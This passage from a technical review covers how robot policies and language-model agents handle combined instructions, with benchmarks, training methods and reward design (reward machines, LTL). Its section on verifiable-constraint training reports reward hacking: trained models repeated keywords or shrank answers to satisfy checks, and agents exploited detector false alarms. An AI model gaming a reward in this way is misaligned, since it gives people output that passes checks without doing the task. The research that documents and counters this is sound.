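*MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger group of models in simulation. Its benchmark, released in November, has 48 new scenes built from the objects and skills in RoboTwin, the simulation that RoboCombine also uses. In one scene, the robot has to put a tea box in a basket and then press a bell. Another adds a second object that the robot must leave alone.

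They tested twelve policies that had learned from RoboTwin's ordinary demonstrations, with 100 attempts per scene. They excluded two from their conclusions about instruction following, because one expects task names instead of sentences and the other could hardly do the original tasks. Of the remaining ten, six had learned from other robot data before training on RoboTwin, while four had started from models of language, images or video and learned robot movements only from RoboTwin. Comparing these two groups can help show whether broader robot data improves instruction following.

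| Average of | All six kinds of task (%) | Sequences of skills (%) | Mixed combinations (%) | Followed every instruction in a scene (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six policies with earlier robot training | 36 | 36 | 15 | 5 |
| Four policies without it | 27 | 26 | 5 | 3 |

The policies with earlier robot training succeeded more often, including on mixed combinations, but they also differ from the others in design. The best of the ten policies still averaged only 23% on mixed combinations and 41% on sequences.

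The last column comes from a stricter test, in which Li and colleagues started the robot from exactly the same state several times and asked for a different object each time. A policy passes only if it goes for the right object every time, so one that always goes for the same object fails. A policy that chose at random would pass a quarter of the time with two objects and one time in 27 with three.

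Across ten scenes, random choice would succeed 16% of the time. The ten policies succeeded in 39 of 1,000 starting states (3.9%). In 68% of the starting states, the robot moved the same object first regardless of the instruction. Training on broad robot data made almost no difference to this problem.

Li and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. The policies generally had the necessary skills, since nine of the ten succeeded most of the time on at least nine of the ten related training tasks. The new scenes were not the cause either, because the same thing happened in the training scenes. When told to pick up the blue block in those scenes, five of six policies never moved it first in a combined 100 runs. The sixth, π0.5, did so in 15 of 20 runs.

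The likely cause is the training data. Each of RoboTwin's block tasks has one fixed goal, so the robot never needs the instruction to know which block to choose. In the three training tasks that Li and colleagues checked, the policies tended to choose the block that is moved first in the demonstrations. They did not retrain any policies to confirm this explanation, but it fits the earlier finding that training on changed instructions helps.

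Some policies did better than others, although all were reportedly trained on the same RoboTwin demonstrations. In a scene with red, green and blue blocks, LingBot-VA followed all three instructions from all ten starting states, and π0.5 did so from six. Both had earlier robot training, as did some of the policies that failed.

Li and colleagues also examined Motus, which predicts video of the scene while choosing the robot's movements. In 77 of 80 runs, the video clearly showed which object the robot would approach, and the robot always then approached that object. In 46 of those 77 runs, it was the wrong object. A predicted picture can therefore repeat the policy's mistake, though it can also guide the robot to a new combination, as with π0.7 and the microwave.

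These results don't contradict those for π0.7, because all of the policies in ATOM-Bench and ManipScope had gone through training on a narrow set of tasks. Neither benchmark includes π0.7, so there is no direct comparison. Fine-tuning remains common, and Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) invites customers to fine-tune the company's latest models on their own data. Customer demonstrations that lack variety could bring back the vision shortcut.

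Reports about other new models are harder to assess. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026) describes a robot that learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When the researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with the banana. It combined a known action with a new tool, but one demonstration doesn't show how often such combinations work.

### General-purpose models in control

The best results in ManipScope came from general-purpose AI models that control the robot by calling software tools. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each averaged 76% over the six kinds of task, compared with 42% for the best ordinary policy on the same starting states. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached 63%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 29%. In the test with changing targets, a GPT-6 agent followed every instruction from 44 of 50 starting states.

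These comparisons aren't entirely even, because the agents receive measurements of the robot's state and feedback from their tools, and can take much longer. GPT-6 Astra needed about 12 minutes per attempt and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly five. Still, the comparisons show that the instructions were clear and the tasks possible.

Li and colleagues also had an agent choose the object while an ordinary policy, DM0.5, moved the arm. In three scenes where DM0.5 had never followed every instruction by itself, it did so with the agent's help from seven, six and three of ten starting states. Like the results with ReGuide, this suggests that much of what such policies lack is the ability to choose the target, although the arm still often failed.

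Companies are already changing their plans because of what general-purpose models can do. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved its robotics researchers to other teams as its general models began to control robots.

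## Language-model agents given several requirements at once

A language model that fills in web forms can do each of several tasks reliably and still fail when one request combines them, even though it avoids many of the physical problems that robots have when switching from one task to the next. If the model's output is text, the request may list requirements that the text must meet all at once, such as a word limit and a set of keywords.

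### Web tasks joined by "and then"

MiniWoB is a collection of small simulated web pages, each with one task, such as ticking boxes or entering a password twice. By 2023, language-model agents did these tasks about as well as people. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) introduced CompWoB, a set of 50 compound tasks. Each combines two to eight MiniWoB tasks, mostly easy ones, and joins their instructions with "and then". The agent succeeds only if it completes every part.

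The experiments covered two kinds of agent, neither of which had seen a compound task. Prompted agents used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with worked examples of single tasks in the prompt. Fine-tuned agents were smaller models, with at most 3 billion parameters, trained on demonstrations of single tasks.

| Agents | Single tasks (%) | Compound tasks (%) | Compound tasks, instructions reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
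| Prompted, GPT-3.5 (average) | 94.0 | 24.9 | 18.0 |
| Best prompted method, with GPT-4 | 94.0 | 56.0 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuned (average) | 85.4 | 54.8 | 31.0 |

The best fine-tuned agent fell from 95.2% to 61.5%.

For the prompted agents, the drop is much larger than their failures on single tasks would predict. An agent that succeeds on 94% of single tasks would complete eight in a row 61% of the time if failures were independent, and most of the compound tasks had only two or three parts. These agents often skipped a step. For example, one agent that was told to click button ONE, then button TWO, then tick three boxes began with button TWO.

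The reversed instructions asked for the same actions in the same order but mentioned the first action last, as in "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button". Performance fell most for fine-tuned agents, probably because the instructions in their training data always listed actions in the order to perform them. Van der Meer and colleagues' BabyAI agents, which were trained on both "before" and "after", learned the order of two sub-goals almost perfectly.

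### Later web agents

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*, extended CompWoB to 600 tasks with three to eight parts on one page. As the number of parts rose from three to eight, success fell from 85% to 19% for Qwen3-8B and from 97% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini. If the agents had completed each part as reliably as in the three-part tasks, they would have succeeded on about 65% and 92% of the eight-part tasks, respectively.

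Their remedy is to have the model split the page into pieces, each with its own sub-goal. The model tries each piece in an isolated copy, where a script checks its actions, and then uses its successful attempts as examples for the full task. This raised success with eight parts to 61% and 88%, close to the expected figures. The models could evidently handle the parts, and most of the extra loss came from facing them all together, though some of the gain may come from the feedback and retries that the method also provides.

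On more realistic websites, combining steps seems to cause few failures beyond those of the individual steps. For *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 65 linked websites and 369 tasks from 37 basic interactions, such as setting a filter or dragging a slider. They tested ten openly available agents with 4 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the agents succeeded on 62% of one-step tasks, and their success rate on $n$-step tasks stayed within 3.8 percentage points of $0.62^n$.

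Practising single steps barely improved performance on whole tasks in one study, although that pattern suggests it should. Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,128 recordings, nearly all of single interactions. On websites held out of training, its success on single interactions rose from 55.3% to 80.3%, but its success on whole tasks rose only from 38.7% to 39.2%. The model had learned from very short episodes and often stopped too early.

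Training on single tasks became useful when a planner gave the model one step at a time. With the planner, the untrained model completed 45.2% of whole tasks and the trained model completed 58.1%. The planner was an untrained copy of Qwen3.5-4B, so the model could already divide a request into steps. As with robots in RoboCombine, training on single tasks did not teach the model to move from one task to the next.

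Pham-Dinh and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models. GPT-5.5's result on the twenty-step chains of APIFlow-Bench suggests that the performance of stronger models drops much less over a long task, although those chains don't involve web pages.

### Combining badly and leaving things out

An agent can fail to meet a list of requirements because it can't satisfy them together, or because it drops one. In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) measured both kinds of failure. They asked 36 models to write a sentence that used four given words in a specified order, and tried all 24 orders of each set of words.

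The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, included the words 98.9% of the time, but only 75.3% of its sentences that included all four words had them in the right order. For GPT-4o, the figures were 96.7% and 55.2%. The stronger models sometimes left out a word, as Llama did with "wear" when given "number, wear, shirt, run", but they mostly failed on the order.

Llama produced all four words in the listed order 19% of the time without the instruction about order and 74% with it, so the models had not simply overlooked the instruction. Adding one good example to the prompt raised the 74% to 88%. Weaker models often fell back on the most natural sentence. Gemma 2 2B answered every ordering of "dock, dog, jump, water" with the same sentence about a dog jumping off a dock. Some orders are awkward in English, but for each one, at least one of the 36 models wrote a correct sentence. All of these models date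 from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

Omissions matter more in very long lists. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 keywords in a text. The strongest models did well up to a certain number of keywords and then declined more sharply. Including one more keyword is easy, so the models were probably dropping requirements rather than being unable to combine them.

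A requirement's position in the list can also affect whether a model follows it. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early requirements more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better with late ones. Nearly all the models did noticeably worse with more than 15 requirements.

### Success as the list grows

With shorter lists, models fail mainly because each requirement is another chance to make a mistake. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing short texts under one to twelve constraints. A typical prompt asked for an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e" and no word longer than eight letters. Vasileva excluded combinations known to be impossible and used programs to check every constraint.

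GPT-5.5 did best, but its rate of meeting every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below 50% at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. To meet seven independent constraints even half of the time, a model must meet each one about 91% of the time. The test did not include the GPT-6 models.

Individual constraints also became harder to meet in longer lists. Averaged over all models, the success rate for each constraint among $k$ was close to

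$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1},$$

which gives 41% at eight constraints. The models met all eight 5.7% of the time. Vasileva describes failures as nearly independent, but eight independent constraints at 41% would all succeed less than 0.1% of the time. The most likely reason for the difference is that the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones, which makes failures cluster.

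Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the decline, because the order of the constraints made almost no difference. Performance fell most on constraints that a model must track throughout the text, such as exact counts. Asking the models to plan first didn't help. Letting them correct their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the number of constraints they could handle by only one or two.

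*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads the constraints over a conversation, which tests memory more directly. The user made four to ten requests and stated up to three constraints, and the final answer had to satisfy all of them. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.4% of tasks. Average success across the models fell from 33.4% on tasks with one constraint to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three.

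Models met constraints from the first turn as often as those from the last, and longer conversations made no difference. The success rate for individual constraints did not fall either, staying between 33% and 40%. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved within eight attempts, which may have removed the hardest combinations of constraints. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%.

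Memory may matter more in longer conversations. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by more than 11% over a conversation with one constraint, and by more than 38% with several.

Long lists of requirements are much easier to meet when each requirement applies to only one section of a document. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tested models on this kind of task with up to 80 requirements per document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1. For short documents, its score fell only from 0.97 with the shortest lists to 0.93 with the longest, while Claude Fable 5's fell from 0.92 to 0.81 and the small GPT-5 nano's from 0.71 to 0.47. When every requirement applied to the whole text, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.65, despite far fewer requirements. These scores give credit for each requirement met, so they can't be compared with the all-or-nothing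 rates above.

### Training on constraints that a program can check

If a program can check a constraint, it can also supply a reward for training. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used such rewards to train language models by reinforcement learning. They took ordinary requests and added one to six constraints, such as a maximum number of sentences. The reward is a weighted sum over the constraints, so an answer that meets two out of three still gets part of the reward.

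The models were tested on two sets of prompts. IFEval uses 25 types of constraint that were also in the training data. IFBench, created for the study, uses 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. For a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, training raised the score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The IFBench result shows some transfer to new types of constraint, rather than to new combinations of familiar ones.

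Training on up to five or six constraints at once worked better than training on up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on short lists of constraints can handle longer ones, because no test prompt had more than three.

Pyatkin and colleagues also changed the numbers inside the constraints. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than one trained and tested on the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better.

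As a serious side effect, the training lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. The reward measured whether an answer met the constraints but not whether it was any good. When one prompt asked how a flower shop should set its prices and required certain keywords, the trained model printed the keywords over and over in bold instead of answering the question.

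To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that scores the answer as a whole. If $V$ is the reward for the constraints, $S$ the reward model's score and $\alpha$ roughly its average score, the final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>\alpha\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le\alpha\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0.\end{cases}$$

With this reward, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, so most of the gain on new constraints was lost.

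Goldstein and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints. The reward reached its maximum, while the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 and later to 18. Some answers contained only the required keywords. They then trained the model on their own documents, where another language model also judged whether each section had the requested content. The answers did not degrade in this way, even when the constraints applied to the whole text.

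However, rewarding content improved the model only slightly on unfamiliar requirements. Its IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 27.8%, compared with 43.0% after training on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints. On AdvancedIF, a test with requirements written by people, rewarding content raised the score from 39.2% to 40.1%, while training on those constraints lowered it to 37.4%.

### Rewarding the whole answer or its parts

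A reward can also require the whole answer to be exactly right. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared such a reward with one that gives credit for correct parts and structure. Each of their tasks has a single right answer. In SCAN, for example, the answer to "jump twice and turn left" is JUMP JUMP LTURN.

The whole-answer reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The partial-credit reward is

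$$R = 0.1\,\frac{|P\cap P^*|}{|P^*|} + 0.2\,\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C^*|}\mathbf{1}[C_i=C_i^*].$$

Here $P$ is the set of different actions in the model's answer, and $C$ is the answer's pattern, with each action replaced by a placeholder. The starred versions are the same quantities for the correct answer. For JUMP JUMP LTURN, $P$ is {JUMP, LTURN} and $C$ is $x_1x_1x_2$.

This formula can reward a wrong answer as highly as the right one. If the placeholders are numbered in order of appearance, LTURN LTURN JUMP has the same set and pattern as the correct answer, so it gets the full reward. Extra actions at the end don't lower the reward either. Fu and Liu first trained the models on correct answers, which probably kept them from exploiting these gaps.

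They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on SCAN and three tasks that turn sentences or questions into formal expressions. COGS uses general English sentences, GeoQuery uses questions about geography, and CFQ uses database questions split using the method from *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. Each table cell gives exact-match accuracy for Llama, then Qwen.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning (%) | Whole-answer reward (%) | Partial-credit reward (%) |
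|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer answers | 11.9 / 18.4 | 18.5 / 22.7 | 23.4 / 21.8 |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69.0 / 78.1 | 71.5 / 79.1 | 70.7 / 78.8 |
| COGS | 81.1 / 82.1 | 83.9 / 83.2 | 82.9 / 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new question structures | 50.4 / 73.7 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 52.1 / 77.9 |
| GeoQuery, longer answers | 43.2 / 28.2 | 45.9 / 32.1 | 46.2 / 33.8 |
| CFQ (average of three splits) | 81.1 / 78.7 | 83.1 / 80.5 | 83.9 / 80.8 |

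Both rewards beat supervised fine-tuning on every test, usually by only one to four percentage points. Neither reward was consistently better. Partial credit helped Llama most with longer SCAN answers, but Qwen did slightly worse with it on the same test.

Reinforcement learning seems to have made the models choose better among answers they could already produce. On the longer SCAN answers, Llama's first attempt was right 11.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after reinforcement learning with the whole-answer reward and 23.9% with partial credit. The chance that at least one of ten attempts was right was nearly the same for all three, at 23.8%, 23.8% and 24.4%. The supervised models' wrong answers also contained more fragments common in the training data, which suggests that these models were falling back on familiar combinations.

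## Rewards assembled from separately grounded goals

A program can check whether an essay has three paragraphs, so researchers can reward a language model for any combination of such requirements. Goals for a robot are usually harder to check. To reward a robot for opening a drawer and lifting a red box, developers must be able to tell from its sensors that the drawer is open and the box is off the table.

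A composed reward has a separate detector for each goal and combines their outputs by a fixed rule. An end-to-end learned reward is a single trained network that takes the whole instruction and the observations and returns a score. The fixed rule applies to every new combination of goals, so a composed reward needs no new training as long as its detectors still work. An end-to-end reward has to generalize to new combinations, just as a policy does.

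### Three ways to score "A and B"

Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how far the agent has achieved goals A and B. Three simple rules for scoring "A and B" are a sum, a product and a minimum:

$$R_{\text{sum}}=\frac{s_A+s_B}{2},\qquad R_{\text{prod}}=s_A\,s_B,\qquad R_{\min}=\min(s_A,s_B).$$

| Open the drawer (A) and lift the box (B) | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
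| A done, B not started | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both half done | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A done, B half done | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both done | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum gives half the full reward for achieving only A, and with ten goals it gives 90% for achieving nine. This can teach an agent to give up on the harder goal. Suppose the agent can always open the drawer, but when it also attempts the goal involving the box, it achieves both goals 40% of the time and neither otherwise. Under the sum, opening the drawer alone gives a reward of 0.5, while attempting both gives 0.4 on average, so the agent gets more reward by leaving the box alone. Under the other two rules, opening the drawer alone gives no reward.

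Partial credit can be useful during training, as it was for the BabyAI-XGen agents that got a reward for each sub-goal. Multiplying the goal scores or taking their minimum gives no reward for progress on goal A until the agent makes some progress on goal B. The minimum also stays the same when A improves while B is further behind. Once both scores are above zero, the product rises with progress on either goal, but it shrinks as goals are added, so ten goals at 0.9 each give only 0.35.

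If the detectors output only 0 or 1, the product and the minimum of their outputs are the same. The agent gets the reward when every detector outputs 1, and otherwise gets nothing.

### How detector errors add up

Suppose each detector misses a satisfied goal 5% of the time, independently of the others. With two goals, at least one detector misses in $1-0.95^2 = 9.75\%$ of successes, and the agent wrongly receives no reward for them. With ten goals, this rises to about 40%.

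False alarms, by contrast, become less likely to trigger the full reward as the number of unmet goals grows. Suppose each detector also fires 5% of the time when its goal is not met. If neither of two goals is met, both detectors have to misfire, which happens only 0.25% of the time. When the agent has nearly finished and only one goal is unmet, a single false alarm is enough to trigger the full reward.

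These figures are for a single check. If the detectors run at every step and their errors are independent, a later check will soon correct a miss as long as the agent stays in the right place. Under the same conditions, an agent that has met all goals but one will almost certainly trigger a false alarm within 100 steps.

A trained detector gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input, so its errors are not independent. It might mistake a box propped against the drawer for a lifted one. A detector with a 5% error rate is wrong in 5% of the test situations, but an agent can learn to produce one of those situations every time.

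Reinforcement learning pushes the agent toward triggering false alarms, especially when the real goal is hard. Suppose that early in training, the agent lifts the box in one attempt out of 1,000 but in 50 others is rewarded without lifting it. About 98% of its rewards come from these false alarms, and training makes the actions that led to them more frequent.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that vision-language models used as rewards gave high scores even when the researchers changed the instruction or the recorded behaviour so that the two no longer matched. In its experiments, false alarms did more harm than misses. Agents with no reward for following instructions, which is like missing every success, did better than agents whose simulated reward included false alarms. One simulated reward ignored the order of the instructions and rewarded later steps before earlier ones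 were finished, so the agent got stuck repeating useless actions.

A stricter detector is one way to reduce false alarms. *VLAW* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge videos of a robot, but the model's yes-or-no answers were "yes" too often. Counting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false alarms. However, stricter detectors usually miss more real successes, and these misses accumulate as the number of goals in the instruction grows.

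### Learning the symbols first

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) composed a reward from detectors learned from data. They start with a list of symbols, each standing for something that is true or false at any moment, such as "the left drawer is open". Grounding a symbol means learning to recognize from observations when it is true.

They tested the method in two simulated worlds. GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 grid with six objects, and its five symbols indicate whether the agent is at a red, green, blue, triangular or circular object. DrawerWorld has a robot gripper, two drawers and three coloured boxes. Its eleven symbols indicate which drawers are open, which boxes the robot has lifted and which box is in which drawer. The DrawerWorld agent receives positions as numbers, so it doesn't have to recognize objects in camera images.

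The GeoGrid data consist of 5,000 recordings of an agent acting at random for 100 steps. For DrawerWorld, the researchers steered the robot by hand through 350 recordings, and it never deliberately handled more than one box in a single recording. A hand-written program labelled every step with the symbols that were true, although people could have done this instead. GeoGrid required a lot of labelling, at half a million steps, but the labels cover only five symbols and no complete tasks.

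The method then has three stages:

1. A network learns from the labelled recordings to predict which symbols are true.
2. A person writes the new task as a reward machine, which combines the symbols.
3. The agent learns the task by reinforcement learning, with rewards computed from the predicted symbols. It never receives the true labels or the true reward.

### What a reward machine does

A reward machine is a small diagram of states joined by arrows, each labeled with a logical condition and a reward. For "lift the red box, then the blue box, then the green box", the machine starts in a state for lifting the red box. When the detector registers that the robot has lifted it, the machine moves to a state for lifting the blue box, then to one for lifting the green box. The last arrow gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

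Formally, the machine has a set of states $U$, a starting state $u_0$, a set of final states, a list of symbols and two functions. If $\hat L(s_t)$ is the set of symbols that the network predicts to be true at time $t$, then

$$u_t=\delta_u\big(u_{t-1},\hat L(s_t)\big),\qquad r_t=\delta_r\big(u_{t-1},\hat L(s_t)\big).$$

The first function gives the machine's next state and the second gives the reward. The policy receives the machine's state as well as the observation, so it doesn't need its own memory of which boxes the agent has lifted. The definition in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also includes a rejecting state, for failures that the agent can't undo.

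An arrow's condition can be a conjunction, such as "red and triangle", and the order of the arrows expresses "then". Because the machine stores its progress, a false detection in a single frame can move it to the next state and remove a sub-goal for the rest of the episode. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) addresses such problems by treating the meaning of the symbols as uncertain while the agent acts.

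### Guiding the agent towards a reward

A correct reward is of little use if the agent never receives it. A robot that moves at random will hardly ever lift one box, let alone three in order, so Li and colleagues add shaping, which is extra reward for getting closer to the goal.

For each symbol and its negation, a second network estimates a value, $V$, between 0 and 1. The value is high if the agent can make the symbol true soon. GeoGrid needs ten such values and DrawerWorld needs 22. Fuzzy logic, which extends "and" and "or" to numbers between 0 and 1, combines them:

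$$V_{A\text{ and }B}(s)\approx\min\big(V_A(s),V_B(s)\big),\qquad V_{A\text{ or }B}(s)\approx\max\big(V_A(s),V_B(s)\big).$$

With five symbols, there are about 4.3 billion logically different conditions, and these rules give an estimate for every one of them. To extend the estimates to a whole machine, the method looks at each arrow out of the current state. It multiplies the value of the arrow's condition by the reward to expect from following that arrow, and takes the highest result:

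$$V(s,u)\approx\max_{(u',\varphi,r)}\Big[V_\varphi(s)\,\big(r+\gamma\,v(u')\big)\Big].$$

Here $\varphi$ is the condition, $r$ is the arrow's reward, $\gamma$ is a discount for delay, and $v(u')$ is a rough estimate of the value of the machine's next state.

The minimum rule, which values a combination of goals at the lowest of their separate values, never underestimates the true value. Suppose the agent is two steps from a red circle, three from a green triangle and eight from the only red triangle. With a discount of 0.97 per step, the value of "red" is about 0.94 and the value of "triangle" about 0.91, so the rule gives 0.91 for "red and triangle". The true value is 0.97⁸, or about 0.78. If two conditions can never be true together, the true value is zero, but the rule may still give a high number.

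These errors do limited harm because the shaping only guides the agent, and the machine still determines what counts as success. At each step, the agent gets a bonus proportional to the change in $V$. Over an episode, these bonuses add up to the final value minus the initial one, so the agent can't collect more by moving back and forth. The standard version also discounts the next value, which guarantees that shaping does not change the best policy. Li and colleagues gave up some of that guarantee by omitting the discount, because the agents learned much better without it.

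### Results on rare and unseen tasks

The researchers compared their method with a network that learned the rewards for the test tasks directly, from the same recordings. The scores below use the true rewards, which the agents never saw. A score of 1 means success, except in the second task, where the score is the number of completed rounds, and the fifth, where it is the number of time steps.

| Task | Average in the data | Best in the data | Composed reward with shaping | Composed reward without shaping | Directly learned reward |
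|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, then blue triangle | 0.04 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
| The same sequence, repeatedly | 0.04 | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 |
| All six objects, in order of colour | 0.00 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Three colours in order, no triangles | −0.84 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Hold up the red box | 41.7 | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Find and lift the green box | 0.22 | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

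A seventh task was to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in turn. The recordings contained no successful examples of this, but the robot learned it with the composed reward and shaping. The weakest result, 0.61, was on a task that the recordings included, so an unfamiliar combination can't explain it.

The directly learned reward failed in two ways. In GeoGrid, it gave almost no reward for most tasks, probably because the recordings contained so few successes. In DrawerWorld, it gave large rewards for behaviour that achieved nothing, so the robot learned to score highly on it while its true score stayed near zero.

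However, this is a weak test of end-to-end language rewards in general. The directly learned network had a separate output for each task and did not read an instruction, so it could not infer a new task from the words. It also had no positive examples of the task with three boxes, which made the split unfair to it by the standard of Geiger and colleagues. The result does show that the same recordings were enough to learn the symbols but not to learn whole tasks one by one.

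Composed rewards also depend on some generalization, because each detector receives the whole scene. The recordings in DrawerWorld never showed the robot lifting several boxes in a row, so the detector for "green box lifted" had to work after earlier lifts had changed the scene. It evidently did, but its input was a list of positions, and a detector trained on camera images might learn to rely on the surroundings, as policies with a vision shortcut do.

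The policy doesn't generalize zero-shot here either. The reward for each new task was available immediately, but the agent started from scratch and practised for 2.5 to 20 million steps.

### Composing values for each object

CERLLA, an agent designed by Cohen and colleagues, needs no further movement training for a new combination of goals. In its 162 BabyAI tasks, it must pick up an object described with "and", "or" and "not", such as "a red object that is not a ball". With six colours and three object types, there are 18 pairs of colour and type, each of which gives eight logical descriptions. Each of the nine single attributes gives two more, with and without "not".

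CERLLA combines values instead of rewards. For each attribute, it has a function $Q(s,g,a)$ that estimates the total future reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ if the agent is aiming for object $g$. The rules are

$$Q_{\text{red and key}}=\min(Q_{\text{red}},Q_{\text{key}}),\qquad Q_{\text{not red}}=(Q_{\max}+Q_{\min})-Q_{\text{red}},$$

where $Q_{\max}$ treats every object as a correct goal and $Q_{\min}$ treats none as correct. "Or" uses the maximum.

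This minimum avoids the mistake in the red triangle example because it compares values for the same object. A nearby red ball scores highly as a red object but poorly as a key, so its combined value is low. Only a red key scores highly on both. Li and colleagues' method loses this information because it measures only how soon the agent can reach something red and how soon it can reach some triangle.

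Keeping a value for every object requires a lot of preparation. Cohen and colleagues spent 19 million steps on it, 18 million of them on learning to pick up the 18 objects. They also had to know every possible goal in advance, which is harder in a home than in BabyAI.

GPT-4 translates each instruction into a logical expression. The symbols have names such as "Symbol_0", which don't indicate the attributes they stand for. GPT-4 proposes ten expressions, and the program tries each one in 100 episodes. Expressions that succeed at least 92% of the time are added to a collection of examples for later prompts. Within 600,000 steps after the preparation, the agent's success rate over all the tasks reached 92%, the same as for an agent given the correct expressions. With GPT-3.5, the agent did no better than the ordinary agents.

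In a separate test, the researchers trained the agents on a random half of the 162 tasks. CERLLA's success was very similar on the other half, while the ordinary agent did clearly worse on held-out tasks, even after 21 million steps. But CERLLA had already practised picking up every object, including the red key, so the test covered new logical descriptions of familiar goals, not recognition of new pairs of colour and type.

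### A policy that reads the formula

Another approach is to give the policy the logical formula itself. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, used linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. In this notation, $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\Box$ means "always". "Go to a red square and then a green square, but never touch a blue one" becomes

$$\Diamond(\text{red}\wedge\Diamond\,\text{green})\wedge\Box\,\neg\text{blue}.$$

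The agent earns 1 when it satisfies the formula and −1 when it makes the formula impossible to satisfy. After every step, a program rewrites the formula to contain only what remains to be done. Once the agent reaches red, the first part becomes $\Diamond\,\text{green}$. A network that follows the formula's grammatical structure processes the rewritten version, and the policy chooses an action. Because the rewards come from a fixed rule, the researchers could train one policy on formulas sampled at random from a huge set.

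The policy receives the whole remaining task as input, which can matter even when each sub-goal is easy. In one example, the agent must reach a blue square and then a green one. Two rooms each have a blue square, but only one has a green square, and the doors lock behind the agent. An agent that pursues only its next sub-goal may enter the wrong room and get stuck. It succeeds half of the time, while an agent that uses the full formula can always succeed.

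Vaezipoor and colleagues tested their agent on a grid of letters, using formulas larger than any in training. The table gives the average reward for the best version of the agent.

| Kind of task | Same size as in training | Longer sequences | More sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit letters in order | 1.00 | 0.98 (up to 15 steps, trained on 5) | 0.99 (up to 12, trained on 4) |
| Also avoid certain letters | 0.97 | 0.99 (up to 6 steps, trained on 3) | 0.64 (up to 3, trained on 2) |

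Since a failed formula scores −1 and running out of time scores 0, an average of 0.64 means the agent succeeded between 64% and 82% of the time. The researchers note that the last test was particularly hard because the agent had trained on at most two sequences at once. The drop must come from the policy, because the reward was correct for every formula. The program had perfect detectors for the letters, and the researchers left learned detectors for later work.

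León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2021), in *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This*, also used ready-made detectors but held out specific combinations. For example, an agent might have to avoid orange lava after training in which "orange" and "lava" appeared only in instructions to reach it. Agents generalized better when their network first inferred the current goal from the instruction and the scene, and kept it separate from a general description of the scene.

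### Who writes the reward machine

Writing a reward machine takes some expertise, but language models can do it. Li and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, to turn English descriptions of the four GeoGrid tasks into machines, with five attempts per task. o3 was right every time. GPT-4o was right on three tasks but failed all five attempts at the one with six objects, which needs a machine with about ten states. Each failed attempt had one wrong transition between states. Such an error makes the reward wrong even if every detector is perfect.

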